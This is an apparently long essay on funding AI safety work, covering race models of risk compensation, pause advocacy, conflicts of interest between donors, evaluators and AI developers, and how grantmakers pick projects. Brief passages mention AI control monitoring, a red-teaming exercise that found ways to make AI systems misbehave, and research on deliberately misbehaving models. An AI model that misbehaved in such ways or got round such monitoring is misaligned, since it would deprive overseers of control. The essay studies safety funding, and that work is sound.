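Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of competing AI companies built by Robert Trager and four colleagues. In this model, a safety breakthrough lets every company make an equally powerful system with less risk. But each company can also respond by accepting more risk to get ahead of the others, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

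Research does lower risk in this model if companies are already making their systems as powerful as they practically can. They have no easy way to trade extra safety for extra performance, so their systems stay safer. Research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because careful companies still have room to make their systems more powerful. If companies are careful, small safety improvements may achieve nothing, and only the largest are sure to help. Research can also raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

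Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a different kind of help, making developers' computing cheaper. They were interested in the "safety tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe. In their model, computing spent on safety improves the odds of avoiding disaster, while better performance usually worsens them. If a developer doubles its computing for both, the odds change by this factor:

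2^(α − θβ)

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes safety. If α and β are both 0.5, cheaper computing for everyone improves the odds by 19% when θ is 0.5 but worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5. It therefore helps only when better performance doesn't make safety too much harder.

Cheaper computing for just one developer can also backfire if the discount is small. If the discount is large enough, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can be careful without being overtaken. A safety grant doesn't work like this, because it pays for knowledge all developers can use. The result is therefore a stronger argument against giving a favoured developer cheap chips than against funding a university laboratory.

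The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on how many developers there are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few developers, the extra resources can still make AGI safer, because each developer can spend more on both safety and speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain is lost when developers respond by moving faster. In the scenario, three developers race from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they kept the same pace, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66%. With the larger improvements Gan tried,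 26% to 34% of the gain was lost to this risk compensation. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, but they show that risk compensation can be substantial and still leave most of the benefit.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some evidence. In a simplified AI race, 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

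The 60% group did not differ significantly from the 90% group in how often it chose unsafe development, though it should have chosen it more often if people simply took more chances when the danger was lower. Players were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. This suggests the pressure to keep up may matter more than the exact level of danger. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main hypotheses had failed. A company planning a new model also has far more time to calculate than someone playing a short game.

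### Paying for regulation or a pause instead

Developers in a race may ignore safety research, so some critics conclude that money would do more good helping to force them to act safely or stop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to this view after two decades of work on alignment. MIRI (2024) said it had grown more doubtful that technical research would succeed in time if policy failed. It now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI (2025) reported that its work in 2025 centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It also talked to policymakers and published a draft international agreement.

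About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These gifts total $16.3 million, less than 1% of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving's technical grants, so he evidently sees reasons to fund both MIRI and that technical work.

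The donor Michael Dickens argues in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. He wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. His favourite groups include MIRI; ControlAI, which lobbies politicians; and PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress. But he doesn't expect a pause to happen. "I don't see any plan that looks feasible," he writes. He believes a pause is the least bad option but admits he has no strong argument for this.

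PauseAI, which is separate from PauseAI US, also campaigns for a pause and wants a binding treaty to secure it. It warned that its money would last only until October 2026.

Gan's race model gives these campaigners some support. In the model, requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing to safety, up from 5%, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. If a common rule made all three developers slow down together, the chance would fall to 6%. That rule would be much harder to get developers or governments to accept, because it would stretch the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and cut capability research almost to nothing.

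But slowing down works in Gan's model only because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing, a delay would mean living with dangerous AI for longer. Dickens's ban also depends on research, since it would last until someone proved that superintelligent AI was safe. Campaigners use research too. In a discussion of PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one of its supporters told a safety researcher that meetings with politicians "could not work if we couldn't point to technical research".

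Money spent lobbying for regulation can also be wasted, or even make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that makes a general-purpose AI and others that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules can make the AI less safe, while stronger rules that cover both kinds of company can make it safer. A donor who pays for lobbying can't be sure which kind of law will pass.

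A well-designed law could both support safety research and slow developers. As Gan explains in the earlier paper on computing budgets, a developer that moves computing from capability research to safety also slows its progress towards AGI. An outside grant doesn't slow the developer, because it takes no chips away from capability research.

The critics therefore have a better case for moving some money to policy than for ending research grants. A tenth of donors' expected 2026 giving would be $185 million, more than 11 times what MIRI raised, though it isn't clear that campaign groups could spend that much well.

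### Whether developers use research that outsiders paid for

If developers ignored all outside research, it couldn't speed them up either, but they clearly use some of it. OpenAI developed RLHF while it was a nonprofit supported by donations, and later used the method in ChatGPT, a highly successful product. But RLHF made AI easier to sell, so its adoption doesn't show that developers would use methods that cost them money or slow them down.

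The clearest recent case is Redwood Research, the donor-funded pioneer of AI control. Its work for OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach links donor money to a developer's response, but it doesn't show that OpenAI adopted Redwood's methods. OpenAI introduced its costly safety monitoring a month after the breach. Control researchers recommend monitoring, but the timing alone can't show where OpenAI got the idea.

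METR's donor-funded study of Anthropic was an outside check that could have embarrassed the company. Anthropic accepted it but redacted much of the evidence. It is unclear whether the findings changed how Anthropic develops AI.

Other groups are still trying to get their work used. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) described plans to work with companies in 2026 so that its research would lead to action more often.

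Nobody seems to have measured what share of donors' research grants changed a developer's methods, or how often the developer would have found the same solution itself. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, so a useful paper could change a training run without its funder finding out. The cases above came to light because they involved a famous product, a public break-in and a published audit.

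## Whether the source of the money changes the research

Funding can change research without anyone faking a result. A funder may influence which questions researchers study, what they report, and who dares to criticise the funder publicly. People often treat these effects as one, but each needs its own evidence and remedy.

Funding can affect what a laboratory studies, reports and says in public in ways that checking its published papers would not reveal. Suppose a developer pays a laboratory to check whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice about weapons. The laboratory does this well, but never studies whether the chatbot makes lonely customers more isolated. It finds two serious faults and reports only one, because its contract requires it to keep the other confidential. A year later the developer breaks a safety promise, and the laboratory keeps quiet because it hopes for more work.

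### Drug companies and drug trials

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, combined 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to draw a favourable conclusion about it. If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 manufacturers' studies would.

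The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Some of the bias probably enters in ways the standard checks don't cover, for instance when a company tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival's. Companies also pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would explain part of the gap without any bias.

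*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles and found that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell. This bias in the choice of questions is harder to spot than a slanted result, because nobody sees the studies that never took place.

*Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox, Chua and colleagues, 1998) is an old but classic study of funding and criticism. It examined 70 articles about a type of heart drug whose safety doctors were disputing. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to the makers, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. The companies may have bought support, or they may have paid people who already liked the drugs. More than a third of the critics had ties too, so financial ties didn't prevent all criticism.

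### What AI companies study and what they hold back

No study of AI safety research is as thorough as the Cochrane review. The best study of research topics is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared papers from five leading AI companies with papers from six universities. They selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

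Someone worried mainly about AGI may welcome that shift towards alignment. But on several of the neglected topics, a bad finding could help somebody sue the company. The study can't show that money caused the pattern, since people who care about alignment may choose to work at these companies.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or none on how groups of AI systems behave together, on designs that are safe from the start, or on models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them. It predicted that companies would have little reason to fill these gaps. Anthropic has since published a good deal on deliberately misbehaving models, so commercial incentives are at best a rough guide to what a company will study.

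The evidence on reporting is more direct, although some of it comes from anonymous employees. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than rivals. The same employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. The company seems to have wanted to avoid trouble in general as well as protect its product.

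*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from new questions and a different set of companies. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so companies with similar commercial incentives can make very different choices.

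Outside researchers also face limits on what they can report. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it may sign confidentiality agreements when it works for a company, so it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models. It refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. That protects criticism after release, but it is most useful to learn about a dangerous fault before release. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that developers can use access to control reporting even when they pay nothing.

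Developers have also used money to discourage criticism. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the story came out, but nobody knows how many people had stayed quiet because of this pressure.

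### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Donors can have a stake in the same companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Macroscopic, as Manifund notes. The FTX exchange later bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic.

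Those four investors are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic. Together with the OpenAI Foundation, these funders account for about 80% of the safety donations expected in 2026. The proportion that comes from AI shares may be lower, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, some of the funders also direct other people's money, and the investors may have sold or given away some of their shares. But most safety donations now pass through organisations whose main backer has invested in a leading AI developer, or through the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of one.

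The newest donors have even closer financial ties to AI companies. According to Olson, Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, and about half its staff take part in donation matching. With a three-to-one match, an employee who gave $1 million could direct $4 million, and any of it still in Anthropic shares would gain or lose value with the company.

Tallinn has defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that well-known founders can raise money without him, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly. He also accepts that the criticism is fair. Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

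Donors clearly influence which questions get studied. Moskovitz and his wife decline some grants that their own staff recommend, but those refusals seem to reflect their politics and priorities more than their shares. The clearest evidence against a simple financial motive is Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI, which campaigns for a halt that would probably destroy much of Anthropic's value. Still, the gift is only 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year, and a donor could sincerely support MIRI while being less critical of Anthropic elsewhere.

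Nobody seems to have compared what donor-funded and other researchers report about the same model. Self-censorship is even harder to study, since a researcher who decides not to write something leaves no record of it.

### The charge against outside evaluators

The sharpest dispute is over the nonprofits that judge whether AI models are safe. In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) called METR financially dependent on Anthropic's success and concluded that it is "on Anthropic's payroll". By his account, Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and pays for much of the network around METR. If Anthropic failed, METR's funders would have less to give.

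That conclusion goes too far, because METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates. The weaker claim is reasonable, though. Suppose a foundation has $5 billion in a developer's shares, and a harsh evaluation would lower their price by 2%. The foundation would lose $100 million, perhaps far more than it gives the evaluator. That could affect the evaluation only if the foundation cared about the loss and the evaluator expected it to care. Bass offers no evidence of either.

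In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a more careful case. He maps the ties between AI companies, donors and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities and some former employees have sold theirs. He argues that the public has to be able to trust the arrangement, not that particular people are cheating. He quotes METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

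A 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and his colleagues found similar ties in social media research. Half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, and most of these ties were not disclosed. Papers with ties also focused less on the effects of features that shape a whole platform. This is some of the best recent evidence that industry ties correlate with the questions researchers choose, although it comes from a neighbouring field and can't show which came first.

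After people from the forum pointed him to AEF-1, their 19-page standard for independent evaluations, Bak-Coleman examined it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard covers whether evaluators work for the developer now, but not whether they recently did or are about to. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years. One person who worked on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist answer was still "No" because the person didn't work there yet. METR reported the talks on its own disclosures page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist question didn't cover them.

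Bak-Coleman also points out that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. But a past job can bias someone in either direction, and *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left after complaining that OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy. In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, OpenAI brought in the interpretability company Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds those shares, a harsh report on OpenAI would help one of Goodfire's owners. Readers need to know about such ties, but can't infer from them which way a report leans.

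The UN has had to answer a similar charge. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent AI panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

Transluce has published the most detailed figures on its funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations and none from the companies themselves. No funder may control what Transluce publishes, and the organisation owns no shares in AI developers. People with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, may not evaluate that developer's systems.

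These rules are stricter than many, and publishing the 38% figure invites this kind of scrutiny. But the figure counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. It would leave out someone who left Anthropic last month with $50 million in shares, or an early investor who never worked there. Transluce would also have to replace almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving, and its staff presumably know that.

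### Safety budgets that follow share prices

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, like a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Stan was writing about Alexander Berger's projection that people with new AI fortunes could give away $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public, which Anthropic did on 19 November. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the safety donations expected in 2026.

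The same money could disappear quickly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund's founder asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude, but would have guessed higher. In such a crash, a donor with half their wealth in AI companies would lose 40% of their total wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would shrink from $130 billion to $26 billion.

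A crash wouldn't necessarily push spending below today's level. If the OpenAI Foundation gave away 1% of the remaining $26 billion each year, it would give $260 million, about what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety in 2026. The organisations most at risk would be those that had hired staff because they expected donations to keep growing. Donors can reduce the danger by selling shares early. One OpenAI shareholder sold $200,000 more than planned after reading an appeal for AI safety donations.

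The link to share prices could shrink safety funding while the danger from AI rises, because share prices track expected profits. Cheap open models could ruin an American developer's business without making AI any safer. A serious accident could wipe out much of the safety field's funding in the same month that governments started asking it for help. Some people still think the link is useful. Tallinn argues that if AI companies boom because AGI is close, safety donors get richer when their money matters most. One of Chen's commenters made the reverse point, that donations might be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled.

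It also matters that so many funders depend on the same source of money. After Coefficient Giving increased its support for the charity evaluator GiveWell, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the movement's two largest funders were now exposed to the same volatile source. Having five donors doesn't protect a nonprofit against a fall in the value of Anthropic shares if all five hold them.

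### What the remedies can cure

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving adopted a policy of normally passing any future shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, so that neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies. This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

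This should weaken one reason to avoid research that could hurt those companies. However, it applies only to future equity, not to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021. The separation is also less complete than it looks, because Coefficient Giving is already a major donor to malaria programmes. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have promised $2 billion for GiveWell's expanded malaria grants in those years. If an AI investment eventually brought the net charity $500 million, Coefficient Giving could give the charity less and spend the difference elsewhere. But the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new money over six years, so the shares may well pay for extra nets rather than replace Coefficient Giving's donations.

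The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their staff. This gives it less reason to go easy on those companies when it chooses what to fund, and its grantees can criticise them without offending a donor who works there. But the rule doesn't cover investors. Astralis ran a $10 million call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with Macroscopic, which, under its old name, invested in Anthropic.

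Refusing employees' money can also mean turning away people who support regulation. Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, refuses donations from corporations and executives at leading AI companies but accepts them from ordinary staff, many of whom, it says, strongly want their own industry regulated. Astralis would have to refuse those people. Refusing company money doesn't protect a critic from other kinds of pressure, either. During its legal fight with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for information about its funding and communications. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind the group, while Encode saw the subpoena as an attempt to intimidate it.

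Other organisations limit how much they depend on any one donor. GiveWell (2017) caps support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found, takes their money only as general support that they can't tie to particular projects. Ten foundations are trying to add new sources of money by committing $500 million over five years to reducing AI developers' control over the technology (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025)). Most of that is likely to go to causes other than AGI safety.

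| Remedy | Which questions get studied | What gets reported | Who dares to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away new shares (Coefficient Giving) | Helps, for companies it invests in from now on | No effect | Helps a little |
| Refusing money from AI companies and staff (Astralis) | Helps | No effect if researchers still need a developer's permission | Helps, unless they need access or want a job there |
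| Capping one donor's share (GiveWell) | Helps if the other donors want different things | Little effect | Helps if the other donors have different interests |
| Accepting only general support (Partnership on AI) | Helps | Little effect | Little effect, since the donor can still stop giving |
| Disclosure and recusal (Transluce) | No effect | Helps readers judge a report, but can't restore missing findings | Little effect |

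These remedies do little about reporting, where the evidence against developers is strongest. Outside evaluators need a contract that lets them publish what they find, with narrow exceptions for security, and that names a third party to settle disputes. METR's right to disclose redactions is a start. A law that gave evaluators access would do more, because a developer couldn't shut out the ones who had embarrassed it.

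### Governments as payers

Ministers have their own reasons to prefer some research questions, even though governments don't own shares in Anthropic. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute launched its Alignment Project five months later, so the change narrowed its work without ending research relevant to AGI.

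American officials intervened more openly. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that new instructions for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and called for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government took the word "safety" out of the institute's name. The AI Action Plan then required the renamed centre to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Politicians chose that question, though the answer may be worth knowing. But AI Forge pays for research on controlling AI, so this pressure hasn't removed AGI safety from the American agenda either.

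At least one government agency has held back results. In October 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, helped run an exercise in which teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. NIST never published the report. People involved told *Wired* that it was one of several AI documents the agency withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials censored themselves before anyone gave an order, much as Bak-Coleman fears evaluators might.

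Government employees usually can't criticise ministers in public, and professors who depend on public grants may be cautious about it too. Some organisations limit government money for this reason. CFG, a European think tank, accepts grants from public institutions but refuses to let governments or corporations be its primary funders, according to CFG's *Our funding*. Researchers on public money don't depend on a developer's share price, but their funding can change after an election.

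### An experiment that could settle the matter

An experiment could separate the influence of money from the kinds of researchers each payer attracts, which comparing existing papers can't do. A developer, a donor with AI shares, a donor without them and a government would each put money into a common pool. The organisers would then recruit auditors and randomly assign each one a payer.

Each auditor would first propose a study, knowing who was paying. Judges who didn't know the payer would rate how much a bad result from that study could hurt an AI developer. Next, under the payer's usual contract, each auditor would test a model in which the organisers had hidden several faults. The organisers could then count how many faults each auditor found and how many of those reached the public report. Finally, while the auditors waited to hear about renewed funding, the organisers would ask their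 opinion of a controversial decision by their payer, once anonymously and once for publication. The gap between the two answers would measure how much they were afraid to say publicly.

Suppose 80% of independently funded auditors would report the worst fault, and developer money reduced that share to 63%, a gap about as large as the one in the drug trials. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 107 auditors in each group, or 428 in all. If each worked for two months, at the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate of $100,000 a year, their time would cost about $7 million, or 0.4% of expected safety donations in 2026. Finding 428 qualified people would be harder than finding the money, so the organisers would probably have to recruit from ordinary cybersecurity and machine learning. They would also have to wait until the end to tell the auditors that the study compared payers, since auditors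 who knew would behave better than usual.

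## How experts turn a vague charitable goal into grants

A donor who wants to make AGI safe usually leaves the choice of projects to grantmakers. Economists have studied why a goal this vague is hard to delegate, and medical research offers the best evidence on how well experts choose between proposals.

### Why success may never be visible

Suppose a donor pays for research that lowers the chance of an AI disaster from 10% to 9.9%. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, the research is worth $100 billion. If AGI then arrives without a disaster, the donor learns almost nothing about whether the research worked, because that outcome had a 90.1% chance if it did and a 90% chance if it didn't. A disaster would be only slightly stronger evidence, because it was nearly as likely with the research as without it.

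Someone who pays for mosquito nets can compare villages that got nets with villages that didn't, but a donor to AGI safety has no second world, without the research, to compare with ours. The research itself is also hard to judge. Lightcone Commons, a platform that connects donors with projects and with people who evaluate them, says there are "very few reliable proxies" for the quality of a grant, and that even fewer are hard to game.

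Experts disagree even about the value of finished work. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding discourage safety researchers from choosing ambitious problems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal mechanisms in detail) had probably been bad for the field, because its researchers could have done something more useful. Shlegeris's organisation works on a different approach, so he isn't a neutral judge. But interpretability has been one of the most popular kinds of safety research, and if leading researchers can't agree on whether it was worth doing, a donor can't expect a clear verdict on her own grants.

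A vague goal also lets the grantmaker choose what the goal means. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes one grantmaker's decision to fund only projects that might delay or prevent an AI that is far more capable than people and doesn't share their aims. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes work on AI's effects on young people and on defence against biological attacks. Both approaches fit the goal of making AI safe, but the two funders would reject many of each other's grants.

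### Paying for the part that can be measured

The donor could try paying for results she can see. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, why this can backfire. They considered a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In the simplest case, the employer pays her like this:

pay = fixed salary + b × measured result

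A higher b makes the worker put more effort into the measured part of the job. If that leaves her with less time or energy for the rest, she does less of the rest. For one measured task and one unmeasured task, with simple assumptions about how tiring each is, the best reward is:

b = (M − k × U) ÷ (1 + n × (1 − k²))

M and U are the value to the employer of extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The number k is 0 if the tasks don't compete for the worker's effort, and rises towards 1 as they compete more. The number n is larger if the measured result depends more on luck and the worker dislikes risk.

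Suppose M is 1, k is 0.5 and n is 1. If the unmeasured task is worthless, b should be 0.57. If the two tasks are equally valuable, b falls to 0.29. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, b is zero, so the employer should pay a plain salary. If it is worth even more, any reward for measured results does harm.

Much safety research is probably close to that last case. A grantmaker can count papers, citations and people trained, but can't measure whether a method would work on an AI that nobody has built. A laboratory that gets more money for each paper will write more papers, perhaps by dropping the slow project that mattered most. Fixed grants with few conditions may be the best a funder can do if the researchers care about the goal themselves. If they don't, a fixed grant gives them little reason to work hard on anything.

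The same problem affects the people who choose the grants. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money donors let them allocate. If all of the roughly $45 million expected in its first round carried the full fee, the 15 evaluators would share $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. This should attract good people, but it rewards them for winning donors' trust, which is easier to observe than good judgement. Lightcone Commons gives donors access to evaluators' records to help them learn whom to trust, but the records help only to the extent that donors can recognise a good grant.

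### Reputation and unclear missions

Many grantmakers get no bonus and work hard partly because they want people to think well of them. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole studied this motive among government officials in a 1999 paper on career concerns. An official gains from working hard if good results make outsiders think she is talented. If outsiders don't know what she was trying to achieve, they learn less about her talent from her results, so she gains less from the effort. The paper therefore gives a reason to prefer agencies with clear, narrow missions.

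A simple model of reputation shows how large the effect could be. If differences in results come equally from talent and luck, outsiders should credit half of an unusually good result to talent. But if the mission is so unclear that confusion about what counts as success adds twice as much noise as luck does, they should credit only a quarter to talent, which halves the official's reward for extra effort.

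An AI safety grantmaker can nearly always name some goal that the grants served. If the research led nowhere, he can say that it trained people, and if those people left to work for an AI developer, he can say that they took safety ideas with them. These can be real benefits, but a donor who accepts any of them after the fact can hardly hold the grantmaker accountable.

One answer is to give each fund a narrower goal. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays only for research on making AI systems accept correction from people. Its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, according to Manifund. Outsiders can more easily tell whether such a fund is meeting its goal, though the goal may turn out to be the wrong one. A donor who splits her money among several narrow funds, each addressing a different danger, still has to decide how much to give to each.

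### How well expert review works in medicine

The US National Institutes of Health spends billions of dollars a year on outside research and relies on scientists to score the proposals. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and her co-authors published an experiment that recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than their scores for different applications. An application's score seemed to depend more on which reviewers it got than on the research it proposed.

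That result is less bad than it sounds, because the reviewers had no really weak proposals to reject. The NIH eventually funded all 25 of the applications, 16 of them at the first attempt. Reviewers who can't agree on which of several good proposals is best may still agree on which proposals are bad.

In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (*Science*, 2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predict a project's results. They followed more than 130,000 research projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with scores one standard deviation worse, a typical gap between applications, received 15% fewer citations and produced 7% fewer papers. These differences remained after Li and Agha accounted for applicants' earlier publications and other factors, so the reviewers seem to have noticed something that a list of past papers wouldn't show.

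Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in 2016. They looked only at applications in the top fifth, the ones that compete for money in a tight year, and found that scores within that group poorly predicted which projects would do well. The two analyses are compatible. Reviewers can probably tell strong proposals from weak ones but struggle to rank the strong ones.

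This is a problem for hits-based giving, which relies on a few big successes. If reviewers can't tell the top 1% from the rest of the top 20%, a funder has to back most of that 20% to be reasonably sure of including the big successes. Safety grantmakers may also be worse at picking them than NIH reviewers, because they often assess new groups with no track record. They could do better if they know the applicants well, but nobody seems to have measured this.

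More reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. Suppose only 20% of the variation in one reviewer's scores reflects real differences in quality and the rest is taste or error. Averaging two reviewers' scores raises that share to 33%, and averaging three raises it to 43%. Reaching 80% would take 16 reviewers. Discussion among reviewers is not a good substitute for adding more of them. In a related study, Pier and her colleagues found that discussion brought scores within a panel closer together but moved the scores of different panels further apart.

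### How safety funders find and choose projects

At a staffed foundation such as Coefficient Giving, much of the work happens before anyone applies. Staff choose a danger, describe research that might reduce it, and persuade good researchers to submit proposals. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, one of its grantmakers reports spending most of their time on getting better proposals. The technical team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, which fits Coefficient Giving's view that staff time is its main constraint. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, had said earlier that the team was short of staff but had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

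In the same account, the grantmaker calls the team's strategy "underdeveloped". If the foundation isn't funding some kind of research, the grantmaker explains, there is a good chance that nobody there has had time to think about it or knows enough to tell good proposals from bad ones. The post was meant to attract job applicants, so the grantmaker had a reason to stress how much a newcomer could change. Still, a researcher whose field has no specialist at the foundation may go unfunded for reasons unrelated to her proposal.

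In regranting, a donor gives individuals budgets, and they can approve grants without persuading a committee. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, or about $15,400 each. These include $200,000 for the research organisation Forethought and $85,000 towards developing a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. Regranting is meant to allow projects like the film, which a committee might never approve, but that freedom is also a risk. Regrantors can act on knowledge that would be hard to put in an application, such as how a researcher behaved when her last project failed, but they can also fund their friends, perhaps without realising it.

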